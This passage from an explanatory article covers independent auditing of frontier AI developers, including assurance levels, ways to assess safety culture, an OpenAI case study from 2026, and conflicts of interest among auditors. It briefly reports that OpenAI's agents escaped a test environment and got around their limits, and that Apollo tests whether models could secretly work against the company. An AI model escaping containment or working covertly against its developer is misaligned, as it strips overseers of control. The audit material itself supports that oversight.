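Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and say the leading ones should reach the second soon. They did not expect the upper two levels to be feasible before 2027.

An AAL-1 audit consists largely of tests on one model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that such results are very hard to apply outside the settings of the test. Readers can also learn little about the company from them. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors reach a correct conclusion about one part and readers apply it to the whole. For example, a developer that guards its customer service well may still store its weights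 carelessly.

An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 would probably not have covered the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped. An AAL-2 auditor reading incident records in early July could have found three separate warnings that agents were getting around their limits, and asked why nobody had connected them.

### How auditors would assess a culture

Brundage and colleagues know of no established precedent for assessing the risk culture of an AI company, so they borrow from other fields. Auditors would read the records of decisions, then ask staff in different departments whether the company really makes decisions that way. They would place the company on a five-stage scale taken from safety engineering. In a "pathological" culture, people deny problems and blame whoever mentions them. A "reactive" organisation acts after an accident, and a "bureaucratic" one relies on procedures.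 "Proactive" and finally "generative" organisations look for weaknesses before they cause harm.

The scale is more useful for framing questions than for grading a company, because one company can be at several stages at once. For example, its security team may look for weaknesses while its product managers treat every warning as an obstacle.

Interviews depend heavily on whether staff feel safe. Suppose that 10 per cent of employees have seen a manager punish someone for raising a concern, and an auditor interviews 30 people chosen at random. If every witness would mention it, the chance of hearing about it at least once is

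1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

If only one witness in ten would take that risk, the chance falls to about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). The auditor therefore has to choose the interviewees, keep their names from the company and tell them so at the start.

Near-miss records provide a check on the interviews. An auditor can pick twenty serious alerts from the security logs and see how many were reported, who read the reports and what changed as a result. If staff reported only two, the company probably has a problem, whatever its employees say in interviews.

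The nuclear industry has done such assessments for decades. The IAEA's method combines documents, questionnaires, interviews, group discussions and direct observation, so that assessors can look for disagreements among them. In the United States, an industry body founded after Three Mile Island sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. The results stay confidential, but they affect a plant's insurance premiums, which gives its owners a reason to care. AI developers would find it harder to admit inspectors from their competitors, because they keep far more secrets from one another than power plants do.

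Airlines run "line operations safety audits", in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records the crew's errors and how they dealt with them, but not their names. Observers notice mistakes that pilots would never report because they didn't know they had made them. An auditor at an AI developer could similarly spend a few weeks with the staff who answer alerts at night. People behave better while someone is watching, but few can keep that up for weeks.

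Surveys are cheaper, and they can reveal a serious problem. In a survey at Boeing, 39 per cent of the employees who certified aircraft on the regulator's behalf reported "undue pressure" from management. But a survey does no good if only the managers who apply the pressure see the results.

### Six questions about OpenAI

An outsider without an auditor's access can still ask specific questions and note how well anyone has confirmed the answers. OpenAI is a good example because outsiders examined it unusually closely in 2026. In the table, "verified" means that someone other than the company has published the evidence, or that anyone can compare the relevant texts.

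| Question | Public record at the end of November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does it notice its own accidents first? | Not in July: Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI stopped the test | Verified |
| Does it warn victims quickly? | It told Australia 30 days after discovering the Medicare break-in | Date of the warning verified; date of discovery self-reported |
| Does it stop work when staff see a warning? | Not in June; on the same day in September | Self-reported |
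| Does it keep its promises? | It promised evaluators the access of an employee; the terms it agreed give them less | Verified |
| Can staff raise concerns safely? | Its policy forbids retaliation; two dismissed researchers suspect it | Unknown |
| Would its defences stop a capable thief? | It described its measures in 2024 and has published no outside test of them | Unknown |

The promise in the fourth row came from Sam Altman, who said in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators with employee-level access. In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other organisations some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still expand them.

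The fifth question arose in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. As with Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024, the public can't tell who is right. If Balesni is right about his colleagues' fear, evaluators will learn less from interviews at OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

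Two of the three verified answers are unfavourable and the other is mixed. This reflects the method as well as OpenAI, because victims, journalists and researchers can document a failure, but a theft that good security prevented leaves no trace outside the company. A developer that nobody has investigated will also have fewer verified failures, so it would be wrong to rank companies by that number.

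An auditor could answer much of what remains unanswered by requesting a few records. A list of everyone disciplined for security breaches in the past two years, noting who had recently raised a concern, would help with the fifth question. For the sixth, the auditor would want the report of the last attempted break-in by hired testers and proof that the company had fixed what they found. A log of every run that staff stopped for a false alarm would show whether the quick response in September was typical.

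### Who pays the auditor and who acts on the findings

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, names no auditors and puts no agency in charge. So the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays, and a bad finding goes to its own board.

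The accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to audit or what counts as independent, an objection Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or agree to examine so little that it finds nothing. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from strict qualifications, but she is right about the gap.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer for months. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer. The collapse of the energy company Enron is a strong precedent for their argument.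 Its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from advising it, and failed to expose the fraud that destroyed the company.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more independent. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic has discussed letting non-profit evaluators cover their own costs, which would remove one source of pressure. Anthropic still decides whom to admit, and it isn't obliged to act on a bad finding.

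Anthropic compares this arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He says six people will struggle just to keep up with the reading. METR also lacks the government authority that bank examiners have.

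At OpenAI, a team of six from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against the company. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This rule is reasonable for technical claims, but it would limit an assessment of culture much more, because a manager's reaction to bad news may be known only from what employees say.

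Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice undertake to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's suggested signs of success are that leaders set the tone, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and anonymous surveys find that employees feel comfortable raising concerns. The developer runs and pays for such surveys itself. It also normally chooses and pays the outside evaluators whom the code requires for some model tests, though the EU's AI Office can appoint its own experts. After a bad finding, the office can use its powers under the AI Act to demand changes or fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but it would find it much easier to prove that a report is missing than that a company's culture is unhealthy.

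American states are moving towards compulsory checks. An audit law such as Illinois's requires developers to be audited, but if the developer still picks and pays the auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as Andersen had. A registry of auditors such as California's could answer Desai's question about who is qualified, if someone tests auditors' competence before listing them and can remove them for bad work.

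Before the auditing industry grows much larger, Brundage and colleagues want to stop developers from both choosing and paying their own auditors. From AAL-3 upwards, they would require auditors' fees to come from someone other than the company being audited. For example, developers might pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire and assign auditors.

### Box-ticking and access to secrets

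Sceptics expect audits to turn into paperwork, and the record of financial auditing supports their concern. The board that the United States created after Enron to inspect public companies' auditors has repeatedly criticised audits that followed the procedures but risked missing deeper problems. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that two people had approved every copy of the weights, even if the second approved each request without opening it.

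Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing their own samples and following a few cases from start to finish, including talking to the person who clicked "approve". They should also vary their questions, because managers who know the questions on a culture survey can coach their staff to give the right answers, which will improve the score without any change in behaviour.

The other common objection is that auditors give spies more people and computers to attack. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that the danger is real. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an intruder who compromised one of its researchers might learn about weaknesses at two developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors use monitored laptops or work on the developer's premises, and dividing the most sensitive material among them. Researchers have also tried protected chips that let an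 evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

The objection is weaker against an audit of culture, which requires meeting minutes, incident reports and conversations but no copy of the weights. It is strongest against a security audit, because the full report lists ways to break in. The developer can keep that report on its own systems, show it to the board and the regulator, and let the auditor publish the overall conclusion and the number of serious weaknesses still unfixed three months later.
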